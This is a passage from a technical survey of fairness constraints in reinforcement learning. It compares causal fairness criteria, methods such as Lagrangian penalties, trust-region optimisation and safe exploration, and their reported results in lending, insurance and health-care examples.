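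Balakrishnan and colleagues obtain most of their principles by choosing the result, the paths and the condition:

| Principle | Component | What it limits or changes | Paths | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group outcome fairness | Causal | Effect on benefit | All | Population average |
| Individual outcome fairness | Causal | Effect on benefit | All | People with given other attributes |
| Group procedural fairness | Causal | Effect on decision | All | Population average |
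| Individual procedural fairness | Causal | Effect on decision | All | People with given other attributes |
| Path-specific procedural fairness | Causal | Effect on decision | Direct only | Population average |
| Luck egalitarianism | Causal | Loss of benefit from attributes people can't control | All | Population average |
| Maximin | Utility | Reward becomes the lowest benefit | None | Everyone affected |
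| Equity theory | Non-causal | Gap in benefit relative to contribution | None | Every pair |

In the insurance example, group procedural fairness limits the 0.32 and path-specific procedural fairness limits the 0.20. Luck egalitarianism uses the same effect as group outcome fairness but doesn't take its absolute value, so it limits how much worse off the attribute makes people, but not how much better off.

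The table makes it easy to write down a principle, but that doesn't show whether the principle will help anyone. Several of these constraints led a simulated government to subsidise nobody.

A zero total effect doesn't guarantee demographic parity, because the total effect equals the observed gap between groups only if nothing confounds the comparison. Suppose an insurer approves 70% of applicants in the north and 30% in the south, without looking at ethnicity. In one ethnic group 80% of people live in the north, and in another 30% do, so their approval rates are 62% and 42%. If both ethnicity and region reflect where people's grandparents settled, and ethnicity doesn't itself affect where people live, then ethnicity's total effect on approval is zero despite the gap of 20 percentage points. A designer who knows each applicant's region can correct for the confounding by comparing people within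 the same region.

Balakrishnan and colleagues assume there are no hidden confounders, and suggest limiting an upper bound on the effect if there are. This is safe, but it could force the policy to correct an effect that doesn't exist.

The individual versions require still more knowledge. For example, an applicant with G = 0 who is in poor health might have a 0.30 chance of approval. Their chance with G = 1 depends on whether they would then have been healthy. Out of 100 people, 50 are healthy with G = 0 and 80 would be with G = 1. At least 30 of the 50 in poor health must therefore become healthy, and all 50 might if 20 of the healthy people became ill. The applicant's chance of approval with G = 1 is then between 0.74 and 0.90, so the effect of G on people like this is between 0.44 and 0.60. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the structural equations, even with a correct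 graph and unlimited data about each group.

### Changing the data instead

Some methods remove the unfair influence from the data and then learn a policy without adding a cost. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) use the example of a child abuse hotline, where screeners decide whether to send a caseworker. Race must not directly affect that decision, though an effect through behaviour that actually predicts abuse might be acceptable. Race also shouldn't affect whether the authorities separate a child from the family, directly or through the screener's decision.

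Nabi and colleagues look for a "fair world", the probability distribution that keeps every forbidden effect within set bounds, usually zero, while staying as close as possible to the recorded distribution. A sequence of K decisions typically has K + 1 such effects, one for each decision and one for the final outcome. The researchers then learn the best policy for that world. This also corrects for past discrimination in the records, which limiting new decisions alone doesn't do. They leave the choice of forbidden paths to policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public.

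However, the people who call the hotline come from the real world. Nabi and colleagues prove that their criteria still hold for new cases if the policy is adapted correctly to those cases. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that this may fail when effects are estimated by inverse probability weighting, a common method. For a total effect, the weights contain only the groups' shares of the population, so the method can adjust only those shares, and the effect doesn't depend on them. In the insurance example, the effect is 0.32 whether 10% or 90% of applicants have G = 1. The objection seems right for that estimator, but not for a fair world that changes the approval probabilities.

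*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2018) defines a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different along the unfair causal paths only. The method corrects the parts of each person's data that the attribute has unfairly affected and bases the decision on the corrected values, so it doesn't have to compute the size of the unfair effect.

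### Counterfactually fair policies

Counterfactual fairness is stricter, because it treats every path from the attribute as unfair. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Nancy, who scores 59 on an admissions test but would have scored 50 as a man. Counterfactual fairness requires her to have the same chance of admission as she would have had as a man. If every woman scores nine points higher than she would have as a man, a college that admits women who score 59 or more must admit men who score 50 or more. A man and a woman with the same score may then get different decisions because of their gender, which a rule requiring equal treatment for equal scores would forbid.

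*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness to repeated decisions. For any history, the policy must choose each action with the same probability if we change the person's attribute but keep their noise terms and past actions fixed. Because past actions are fixed, the policy doesn't have to make up for earlier unfair decisions. Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter version that requires this, and say it lowers the best achievable reward.

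Their method replaces each person's state with a list of the states they would have been in under each value of the attribute. Suppose the average pain score is 5 in one group and 6 in another. A patient from the first group who reports 4 would have reported 5 in the second group, so the new state is the pair (4, 5). A patient from the second group who reports 5 gets the same pair, so any policy that uses only the pair treats the two patients alike.

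In later rounds, the attribute has also influenced earlier states, so the method has to work forward one round at a time:

$$\hat s_t(z')=s_t-\hat\mu(s_{t-1},a_{t-1},z)+\hat\mu\big(\hat s_{t-1}(z'),a_{t-1},z'\big).$$

Here z is the person's actual attribute, z′ is the alternative, and μ̂ predicts the average next state. The subtraction leaves the person's noise, and the last term adds the prediction for a world where the person's attribute is z′. The method treats rewards the same way, then averages them over the attribute's values. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then use the new data. Wang and colleagues prove that if the environment's rules don't change over time, the best policy of this kind needs only the current list of states.

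The method assumes that noise adds to the state, and that nothing unrecorded affects both an action and what follows it. It also requires each person's sensitive attribute as an input to every decision. A law that forbids a lender from using race could therefore rule out the method.

Wang and colleagues' method also has no tolerance to set. They bound the remaining unfairness, but the bound depends on how accurately the method estimates the counterfactual states and the value of actions. They suggest mixing the policy with an unconstrained one to accept more unfairness in exchange for reward. Their bound on lost reward contains the factor 1/(1−γ)³, which is 1,000 for γ = 0.9, so the bound may be loose for long runs.

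*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the assumption about noise. It requires only that each part of the state and the reward have separate noise terms, and that a larger noise term always means a higher value. A person then keeps the same rank in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. If a pain score of 7 is at the 90th percentile for similar patients in one group, the counterfactual score is the 90th percentile in the other, which might be 8. The additive method shifts everyone's score by the same amount, so it gives wrong counterfactual scores when pain scores are more spread out in one group.

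In simulations where noise wasn't additive, the new method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random. It earned less reward than policies that ignored fairness. When noise was additive, it performed about as well as methods designed for that case.

Both papers also analyse data on 207 patients from PowERED, a trial of a 12-week programme for people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, an algorithm assigned each patient a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that would change if the patient's attribute were different.

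| Policy | Analysis | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 2025 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Uses the attribute | 2026 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Leaves the attribute out | 2025 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Leaves the attribute out | 2026 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Sequential preprocessing | 2025 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Sequential preprocessing | 2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
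| Distribution mapping | 2026 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving the attribute out. The causal methods add some further improvement for education and ethnicity but little for sex. In the 2026 analysis, distribution mapping does slightly worse for sex than leaving the attribute out.

Both papers estimate what would have happened to these patients with a different attribute, because it can't be observed. The same preprocessing method scores 0.06 for education in one analysis and 0.14 in the other. The 2026 analysis also measures unfairness using counterfactuals from the distribution-mapping procedure, which probably favours that procedure.

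Wang and colleagues conclude that their method makes access to counsellors fairer without much loss of benefit. But in their analysis, choosing calls at random also reduces the estimated benefit by only about 1%. We therefore can't learn much from the data about how much fairness reduces benefit when the choice of treatment matters more.

### Equal gains in qualification

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) constrains a later result of the decisions, the change in each group's qualifications, such as credit scores. Its criterion, qualification-gain parity, requires the groups' qualifications to improve by the same expected amount over the run. The paper defines the gap between groups as the difference in expected improvement under two interventions on the protected attribute.

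Lear and Zhang assume that nothing confounds the attribute and people's qualifications. Intervening on the attribute then gives the same result as comparing the groups, so the criterion becomes a gap between two group averages. Because each step's gain adds to the total, this gap is the expected value of an ordinary signed cost. They nevertheless penalise the squared gap instead of setting a limit on the gap.

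The causal analysis is more useful for explaining the gap. Lear and Zhang compare the actual policy with one that never lends and with a hypothetical one. Under the hypothetical policy, people's scores move as they do under the actual policy, but each step's gain is what it would have been without a loan. These comparisons divide the gap into three parts: the immediate effect of loans, their delayed effect through changing people's situations, and the part that would exist without any loans.

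The immediate effect is related to benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another would gain one point from a loan, and the rest would gain nothing. A bank that lends to exactly those who would gain satisfies benefit fairness, but the first group gains 0.8 points on average and the second 0.5. The two criteria agree only if potential gains have the same distribution in both groups.

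In their experiments, Lear and Zhang measure gains by the change in the cube of the credit score, because they assume progress is harder at higher levels. Moving from 5 to 6 therefore counts nearly five times as much as moving from 2 to 3. The cube also affects the decomposition, because scores in their simulation can drift up or down whether or not the person gets a loan. If they used the plain change in score and the drift didn't depend on the score, each person's gain without a loan would be the same in every situation, and the delayed effect would be zero.

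Lear and Zhang tested the method in three versions of the lending simulation from *ML-fairness-gym*, two of them with repayment rates estimated from real loan data. It produced smaller gaps in gains than three alternatives, while the bank's profit stayed fairly competitive. They say the smaller gaps are unsurprising because none of the alternatives was designed to reduce them. Penalizing violations of benefit fairness tended to lower profit. Training reduced the immediate effect of loans more than the delayed effect.

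Equal gains leave any initial gap in place. If one group starts 50 points behind and both groups gain 30, that group is still 50 points behind. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version that adds an imaginary round at the start, in which both groups have the same qualifications. The actual initial gap then counts as part of the gain, and the policy has to help close it.

### Fair decisions with fair outcomes

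A training programme can admit two groups at equal rates and still help one more than the other, for example because some participants lack childcare or transport. Bian and colleagues study whether a policy can be fair in both its actions and their outcomes. They consider a single decision per person. In their simpler version, people with the same recorded features must have the same chance of each action and the same expected outcome, whatever their group. (They call this equal opportunity, but it doesn't refer to qualified people in the usual way.)

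For people with a given set of features, let u be the difference between the groups' expected outcomes if everyone is admitted, and v the difference if nobody is. A policy that admits both groups with probability q is fair in its outcomes if

$$q\,u+(1-q)\,v=0.$$

This has a solution between 0 and 1 only if u and v have opposite signs or at least one is zero. If women do 0.1 worse than men after training but 0.3 better without it, the solution is q = 0.75. If women do worse in both cases, admitting men and women at the same rate cannot equalise their outcomes, whatever the rate.

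When the condition holds for everyone, Bian and colleagues say that the fair policy is unique. That leaves no freedom to maximise reward, so the programme has to admit 75% of these applicants even if training helps all of them. Their statement omits one exception, which is that every admission rate is fair if the groups do equally well in both cases.

A policy that is fair in both ways often doesn't exist, so Bian and colleagues measure each kind of unfairness as an average squared gap. Among the policies where reducing one gap would increase the other, they aim for the one with the highest reward. This puts fairness before reward, but the designer sets no threshold for either gap. To find these policies, the method weights the two gaps and minimises the larger weighted gap, because minimising the sum of the weighted gaps can miss some of them. Under several technical conditions, the reward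 of the learned policy approaches that of the target policy as the amount of data grows.

Bian and colleagues applied the method to 18,276 Belgian motor-insurance records, with gender as the protected attribute and a label of high or low risk as the action. Compared with the policy that maximised reward, their policy reduced action unfairness from 0.33 to 0.03 and outcome unfairness from 1.14 to 0.18. The insurer's estimated reward worsened by about 8%, from −9.38 to −10.16. But the records contain no premiums, so the researchers generated them and adjusted them by gender. They also defined the customer's welfare as the negative of the insurer's reward. The results therefore give little evidence about how real customers fared.

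A second study in the paper used data on 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme. The method reduced action unfairness from 0.68 to 0.09 and outcome unfairness from 0.12 to 0.06, while the estimated share of applicants who went on to work in start-ups fell only from 23% to 22%. An alternative that targeted action fairness alone reduced the two unfairness measures to 0.00 and 0.02, but the estimated share working in start-ups was only 15%. The chosen policy therefore wasn't one of the fairest available by the paper's own estimates. The method allows some slack for estimation error, and with so few applicants, that slack seems to have allowed a policy with higher reward but less fairness.

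### What would it mean to change someone's race?

Nobody can change an applicant's race and leave everything else alone, but an experiment can change what the decision-maker perceives, such as the name on an application. This measures a direct effect, so in the insurance example it could reveal the 0.20 but not the 0.12 that runs through health.

Total effects and individual counterfactuals require a larger change, because we have to imagine the applicant growing up as a member of another group, perhaps with different schools, neighbourhoods and income. It isn't clear which of these should change and which belong to the person. A deeper objection is that if belonging to a racial group partly consists of facing such circumstances, they aren't separate effects of race, and it is a mistake to draw a causal arrow from race to schooling. Gender raises similar questions.

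The direct effect is still usable despite this objection, because its formula contains only approval rates and the distribution of health. A regulator can read the 0.20 as the average approval gap between people in equal health, and can limit that gap without deciding what it would mean to change anyone's race. The counterfactual methods can't be reinterpreted this way, because they have to assign each patient the pain score that patient would have had if their race were different.

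## How is a policy found that meets the constraints?

A linear programme finds the best fair policy exactly if the fairness constraint is linear, the transition probabilities are known and there are few enough states to list. Lending rarely meets all of these conditions. A credit file with twenty yes-or-no entries has about a million possible states, and a bank doesn't know in advance how its refusals will affect people's scores. Methods for problems with more states or unknown transition probabilities therefore lack some of the linear programme's guarantees. Some may stop at a policy that isn't the best, and others violate the constraint during training.

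### Adjusting a penalty until the constraint holds

The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary ones. Let R(π) be the average reward per decision, G(π) the gap between two groups, and C the signed cost whose expected value is that gap. For a penalty λ of at least zero, define

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(G(\pi)-\varepsilon\big)=\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,\big[r(s,a)-\lambda\,C(s,a)\big]+\lambda\varepsilon .$$

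The final term, λε, doesn't depend on the policy. For a fixed λ, maximising L is therefore an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which each decision earns its reward minus λ times its cost. The method alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(G(\pi)-\varepsilon)\},$$

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the gap exceeds the tolerance and falls while there is room to spare.

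In the bank example, each majority approval has a cost of 1.25 and each minority approval has a cost of −5, with a gap of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.1. If λ starts at zero and η is 0.1, each update adds 0.01 to λ while the gap stays at 0.2, so λ reaches 0.02 after two updates. This reduces the reward for a majority approval by 0.02 × 1.25 = 0.025 and raises the reward for a minority approval by 0.02 × 5 = 0.10. If loans don't affect later rounds, the best policy approves majority applicants when their expected profit exceeds 0.025 and minority applicants when it exceeds −0.10.

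The constraint therefore sets a separate cut-off for each group. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, the bank breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. The cut-offs are then 80.5% for the majority and 78% for the minority. The minority's cut-off is four times as far from the break-even point because the group is a quarter of the majority's size.

When loans affect later rounds, the bank has to compare the long-run totals of profit and penalty if it offers a loan with those if it refuses. A second multiplier limits gaps in the minority's favour in the same way.

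### Why training can oscillate

For any λ, the maximum of L is at least as high as the reward of the best fair policy. The Lagrangian method minimises this upper bound over λ. Strong duality means the lowest bound equals the best fair policy's reward. With finitely many states and actions and a linear constraint, strong duality holds whenever a fair policy exists, because the problem is a linear programme. Strong duality can fail for neural networks of a fixed size, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their occupancy measures. It can also fail for equal opportunity based on current qualification, where the average of two fair policies may be unfair.

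Strong duality doesn't guarantee that training converges. The bank in the earlier example loses one unit on every loan and must approve at least half of its applicants. Here λ is the bonus for each approval. With η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.05 per update until it passes 1, where the best policy switches from approving nobody to approving everybody. Then λ falls back, and the bank keeps alternating between the two policies. Smaller steps make λ more accurate, but the policy still jumps from one extreme to the other. In practice, λ also overshoots, because training changes the policy gradually and λ keeps rising in the meantime.

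The average over many updates is correct, since the bank approves half of its applicants overall. Picking one of the policies at random at the start gives that average. When there are few states, one can also average the policies' occupancy measures and convert the result into a single memoryless policy with the same expected reward and gap. This conversion isn't practical for large neural networks.

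*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, by Eaton and colleagues, describes a third remedy from Müller and colleagues (2024), who add a regularising term to the Lagrangian and prove that the latest policy converges, not only the average. Slack in one round therefore can't cancel out violations in another.

### Thousands of overlapping groups

Eaton and colleagues use the Lagrangian when there are too many groups to list. They set a floor on the reward that each group g receives, instead of limiting gaps:

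$$V^g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}r(s_t,a_t)\,g(s_t)\Big]\ge\alpha\quad\text{for every group } g,$$

where g(s) is 1 if state s belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. This is linear even if a policy changes how often people are in each group, because nothing divides by the group's size. The drawback is that the same floor is harder to reach for a small group, though a designer can choose a separate floor for each one.

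The method is a repeated game between two algorithms, a regulator and a learner. In each round, the regulator searches for a group that is far below its floor and sets a penalty of C per unit of that group's shortfall. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which rewards to that group count for more. The output is a random choice among the policies from all the rounds. Because the penalty weight λ can't exceed C, the learner may leave a group v below its floor if doing so raises the total reward by more than C × v, so a larger C gives smaller shortfalls.

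The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes can define 59,049 groups, which has a natural logarithm of about 11. A hundred times as many groups would raise the logarithm only to about 16. But the guarantee assumes that the regulator can efficiently find the worst-off group and that the learner can solve each reinforcement-learning problem. In the version for small state spaces, the bound on the number of rounds also contains the number of states to the sixth power.

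A policy drawn from the mixture may badly violate the floors even though the mixture meets them on average. Eaton and colleagues suggest counting only shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy can't cancel a shortfall under another. This seems to make the learner's task harder than they acknowledge. Whether a group falls short depends on its total reward under the policy, so a fixed reward for each state and action can no longer represent the penalty.

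The experiment uses a simpler algorithm, which converges eventually but has no polynomial bound on how long that takes. An agent moves around a network whose nodes belong to three groups and give a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step. Without constraints, it goes to a node with a reward of 0.3 and stays there. With a minimum reward of 0.04 per step for each group, the mixture meets all three minimums after a few iterations. The experiment doesn't test the method's main advantage, which is handling huge numbers of overlapping groups, because it has only three groups and they don't overlap.

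### Searching over whole policies

Wen and colleagues' second algorithm, the constrained cross-entropy method, doesn't need a list of states or a formula for the cost. It keeps a probability distribution over policy parameters and repeatedly moves that distribution towards the parameters that work best. They used it for their lending simulation, which has infinitely many states.

Suppose each iteration samples 100 policies and keeps 10. The algorithm simulates each policy many times to estimate its reward and its gap. If the tolerance is 0.1, it might require an estimated gap of at most 0.08, to allow for estimation error. If 30 policies pass, it keeps the 10 of them with the highest rewards. If only four pass, it keeps the 10 with the smallest gaps out of all 100. It then shifts the sampling distribution towards the policies it kept. The search therefore selects for smaller gaps until enough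 policies pass, and only then selects for higher reward.

Wen and colleagues prove that with enough simulated runs, a policy that passes the stricter test meets the real tolerance with high probability. The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many runs for each candidate policy. They don't prove that the search finds the best fair policy, and it may stop at a local optimum.

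The method only needs to measure the gap, so the gap doesn't have to be a sum of fixed costs. In principle, it could handle the ratios in equal opportunity or a limit on the median person's benefit. But each batch of simulations gives only one estimate of the reward and one of the gap, so training a network with many parameters takes many simulations.

### Small steps with a trust region

Constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm Achiam and colleagues introduced for safety, uses more of the data. It changes a neural network in small steps and checks the constraint at each step. Checking is difficult because the bank has data only from its current policy π_k, but the constraint applies to the next policy.

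The algorithm estimates the next policy's results by combining its action probabilities with the current policy's distribution over states. It uses the advantage A(s,a), which is how much more reward action a brings in state s than the current policy's average there, and a matching advantage A_C for the cost. Each update solves

$$\begin{aligned}\max_\pi\quad &\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad & J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\\ & \text{average KL divergence from }\pi_k\text{ to }\pi\le\delta .\end{aligned}$$

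The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities have changed, and the policies within distance δ of the current policy form the trust region. The estimates do not account for how a new policy changes which states people reach, but they are accurate for small policy changes. Newer solvers still build on this method. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses the same estimates and notes that they match both the true return and its slope at the current policy.

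Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves this problem exactly, the next policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,M}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where M is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. For a gap of 0.1 per decision and γ = 0.9, the threshold d is 1. If δ is 0.01 and M is 0.1, the bound allows an excess of about 1.3, which is more than the threshold itself. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 10 and the permitted excess is about 140. The bound describes the worst case, so actual violations may be much smaller, but it gives a regulator little assurance.

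A more cautious version of the update guarantees that every policy meets the constraint, as long as the starting policy does. Achiam and colleagues don't use it because its steps are too small to be practical. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes another variant that first improves the reward without any constraint and then moves the policy back to the constraint set. According to *GUARD*, this variant also has an upper bound on violations.

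### When the cost changes with the policy

The trust-region method assumes that each state and action has a fixed cost. If the cost C_π itself depends on the policy, a change in policy affects the expected cost in two ways:

$$\nabla\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi C_\pi=\sum_{s,a}(\nabla\nu_\pi)\,C_\pi+\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi\,(\nabla C_\pi).$$

The standard method includes only the first sum. Suppose 60 of a group's 100 qualified applicants get loans, and a small policy change makes 10 more people qualified, of whom 6 get loans. The approval rate is still 60%, because 66 of 110 people get loans, but a solver that keeps the denominator at 100 predicts 66%.

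Taking smaller steps doesn't solve this, because the error shrinks only in proportion to the step. The final policy may well be fair, since the next measurement of the gap will still show any violation. But the solver's estimates of how much each change affects the gap are wrong, so it may end with a policy that earns less than the best fair one. For ratios, the slope formula from the work on Equal Long-term Benefit Rate corrects the error by subtracting the group's current rate for each newly qualified person, which gives a predicted change of 6 − 0.6 × 10 = 0.

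Balakrishnan and colleagues used a standard solver, constrained policy optimisation. In their one-step health-care simulation, the learned policies stayed within every threshold, and those with the highest rewards usually came close to the limit. This is an easy test, because a fixed cost is enough when the government makes only one decision. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave a dedicated solver to future work.

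### Penalising the advantage

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, propose a cheaper method. They start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that prevents large policy changes by clipping each update, and add two penalties to its advantage estimate. Let Δ(s) be the gap so far, which the state records, and ω the tolerated gap. The new advantage is

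$$\beta_0 A(s_t,a_t)+\beta_1\min\{0,\;\omega-\Delta(s_t)\}+\beta_2\min\{0,\;\Delta(s_t)-\Delta(s_{t+1})\},$$

where the β₂ penalty applies only if Δ(s_t) exceeds ω. The β₁ penalty applies whenever the gap is too large, and the β₂ penalty applies when it is too large and still growing.

The β₁ penalty probably has little effect. It is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't favor any action, and apart from the effect of clipping it cancels out of the expected update. The β₂ penalty differs between actions but accounts for only the next step. A penalty in the reward would also discourage actions that widen the gap later. The designer still has to tune β₀, β₁, β₂ and ω, although Yu and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid choosing weights for reward and fairness. They give no bound on violations.

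They tested the method in three simulations, comparing it with constrained policy optimisation and with a version of PPO that subtracts excess unfairness from the reward:

- **Monitoring incidents.** An agent divides six units of attention among several sites, and the sites it neglects have more incidents. With five sites, the two PPO methods did about equally well. With ten sites, the advantage penalty earned more reward and was fairer than the reward penalty. Constrained policy optimisation was about as fair as the advantage penalty but took two to three times as long to train.
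- **Lending.** Constrained policy optimisation was among the fairest methods but failed to make a profit. The advantage penalty earned more than a hand-designed equal-opportunity policy that had access to the true repayment probabilities, but that policy was fairer.
- **Vaccination.** An agent gives out one vaccine at a time in a small social network. The two penalties were equally fair, and the reward penalty earned slightly more.

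Only the monitoring task with ten sites shows a clear advantage over the simple reward penalty. In the lending task, most of the fairness-constrained methods also earned more than PPO without a constraint. Like the higher rewards in the study of Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, this suggests that training did not reach the best policy. Small differences between methods may therefore reflect how well each happened to train.

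A follow-up, *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses separate parts of its method for short-term and long-term fairness. To improve short-term fairness, the method alters some of the recorded actions before each update.

### Staying fair while learning

All these methods can use unfair policies before they find a fair one. That doesn't matter in a simulator, but a bank that learns from real applicants would treat them unfairly in the meantime. Satija and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this with high probability, even though it starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards.

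The algorithm tests a policy using the largest gap between the groups that is consistent with the data. Suppose it estimates that a policy would approve 60% of group 1 and 55% of group 2, and each estimate could be wrong by 3 percentage points. The gap could be as large as 63 − 52 = 11 points, so with a tolerance of 10 points the algorithm doesn't use the policy. If more data reduce the possible error to 2 points, the largest possible gap is 9 points and the algorithm can use the policy.

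In general, the algorithm adds a bonus to one group's estimated benefits and subtracts the same amount from the other's. The size of the bonus falls with the square root of the number of times the algorithm has seen a state and action. For every pair of groups i and j, in both orders, a policy must satisfy

$$J_i^{\text{optimistic}}(\pi)-J_j^{\text{pessimistic}}(\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

Using optimistic estimates for both groups wouldn't be enough, because a policy could be fair in the most favourable model of the world but unfair in the real one.

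The algorithm also needs a starting policy with a known gap ε₀ below ε. In lending, the bank can approve everyone, which has a gap of zero but may be expensive. The algorithm runs this policy until the data show that its gap is at most halfway between ε₀ and ε. From then on, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass the test. Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses, in every episode, has a gap of at most ε. The guarantee applies to each policy's expected gap, so the gap among actual applicants can still exceed ε by chance.

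They also bound the regret, which is the total reward lost over K episodes compared with always using the best fair policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0}\sqrt{Z^3S^3AK}+\frac{H^5Z^5S^3A}{\min\{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0,\,(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0)^2\}},$$

for Z groups, S states per group, A actions and H rounds per episode. The average loss per episode therefore approaches zero as K grows. A starting policy that is only just fair makes the bound much worse, because it leaves little room to try anything else.

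One of the experiments uses River Swim, a standard test in which an agent moves along a row of seven states against a current. With two groups, ten rounds, two actions and ε − ε₀ = 1, the second term of the bound alone is about 2 billion. The agent can't lose more than 200,000 over the 20,000 episodes, so the bound is too loose to be useful at this scale.

The fairness guarantee also requires bonuses that are too large to use in practice. Satija and colleagues report that with these bonuses, the algorithm would need millions of episodes before it stopped using the starting policy. They therefore shrink the bonuses to 0.03% of their theoretical size, so the theorem no longer covers the experiment. The algorithm then stops using the starting policy after about 200 episodes and violates the constraint 3 times, compared with about 2,500 times for a method that treats its estimates as exact.

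Their lending experiment has five rounds, and a refusal can lower the scores of applicants from the disadvantaged group but not those of other applicants. The most profitable policy earns the bank 13.64 and leaves a gap of 50 approved loans between the groups. The best fair policy earns 13.58, or 0.4% less, with a gap of 10 loans. They don't state how many applicants these figures refer to. The algorithm learned with almost no violations when the disadvantaged group made up 10%, 50% or 90% of applicants, again with much smaller bonuses than the theorem requires.

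For larger problems, each group has its own neural network, and the trust-region bounds are extended to the difference between two groups' returns. Updating one network at a time keeps the other group's return fixed. Solving each update exactly takes too much computation, so two approximations are tested. One finds an improved policy and then projects it back onto the policies that the network can represent, and the other uses Lagrange multipliers. An approximate bound on constraint violations is given only for the projection method.

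The groups in these experiments are simulated robots. Half-Cheetah, a running robot, was also simulated with feet twice as large and with ten times the friction. With a tolerance of 1,000 in the difference between returns, ordinary PPO violated the constraint, while both fair methods satisfied it throughout training. In a maze, a small robot could use a shortcut that was too narrow for one five times its size. The starting policy was unfair, so both fair methods exceeded the tolerance of 0.5 early on and met it later, partly by delaying the small robot's progress. The fair methods didn't always meet the tolerance in new test environments, but they came much closer than ordinary PPO.

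Wen and colleagues propose a simpler method for unknown transitions. The bank first follows the worst-case policy, which ignores scores. It then estimates the transition probabilities and commits to one policy. For 20 states, two actions, ten rounds, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their theorem requires a first phase of about 8.5 trillion episodes, even if the bank sees every state-action pair equally often.

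These guarantees rely on counting visits to each state, which is impossible when scores or loan sizes vary continuously. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Yin and colleagues (2023) show that a modified upper-confidence-bound algorithm can handle continuous states and actions. Such algorithms estimate the highest value each option could plausibly have, given the data, and choose the option with the highest estimate.

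### When no policy meets the constraint

If no policy meets the constraint, a linear-programming solver reports that the problem is infeasible. The designer can then treat the tolerance as an unknown and minimise it, which gives the smallest achievable gap. In Wen and colleagues' example, where minority members never receive anything, that gap is 1/2.

Other methods give less certain signs that no policy meets the constraints. If every policy has a gap of 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1, the Lagrangian method with η = 0.1 adds 0.04 to λ at every update and never stops. If λ has a maximum, it reaches that value and stays there while the violation continues. The cross-entropy method keeps ranking policies by their gaps and never compares their rewards. Satija and colleagues' algorithm assumes that a fair policy exists. If the starting policy it treats as fair exceeds the tolerance, the algorithm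 will almost certainly keep using that policy, because the data never show that the policy's gap is small enough.

These signs can also come from slow training or a network that is too small. Training a policy to minimise the gap while ignoring reward is a useful check. If that policy still exceeds the tolerance by more than the estimation error, the constraint is probably infeasible for that kind of network. When the benefit is the loan offer itself, some policy always satisfies demographic parity, so a failure to find one must come from the solver or the network.

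Floors on group rewards can be checked more directly. If rewards can't be negative, a floor of zero is always achievable, and Eaton and colleagues note that one can maximize the floor itself. In their network experiment, a floor of x requires the agent to spend at least x/0.1, x/0.2 and x/0.3 of its time in the three groups. These shares can't add up to more than 1, so no policy can guarantee every group more than about 0.055 per step.

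## How much reward does a fairness constraint cost?

The price of fairness is the share of the best achievable reward that a decision-maker loses by meeting a constraint:

$$\text{price}(\varepsilon)=1-\frac{R^*(\varepsilon)}{R^*}.$$

R*(ε) is the highest reward of any policy that stays within the tolerance ε, and R* is the highest reward of any policy at all. In Wen and colleagues' lending simulation, demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.1 lowered the bank's reward by about 0.3%, from 10.43 to 10.40.

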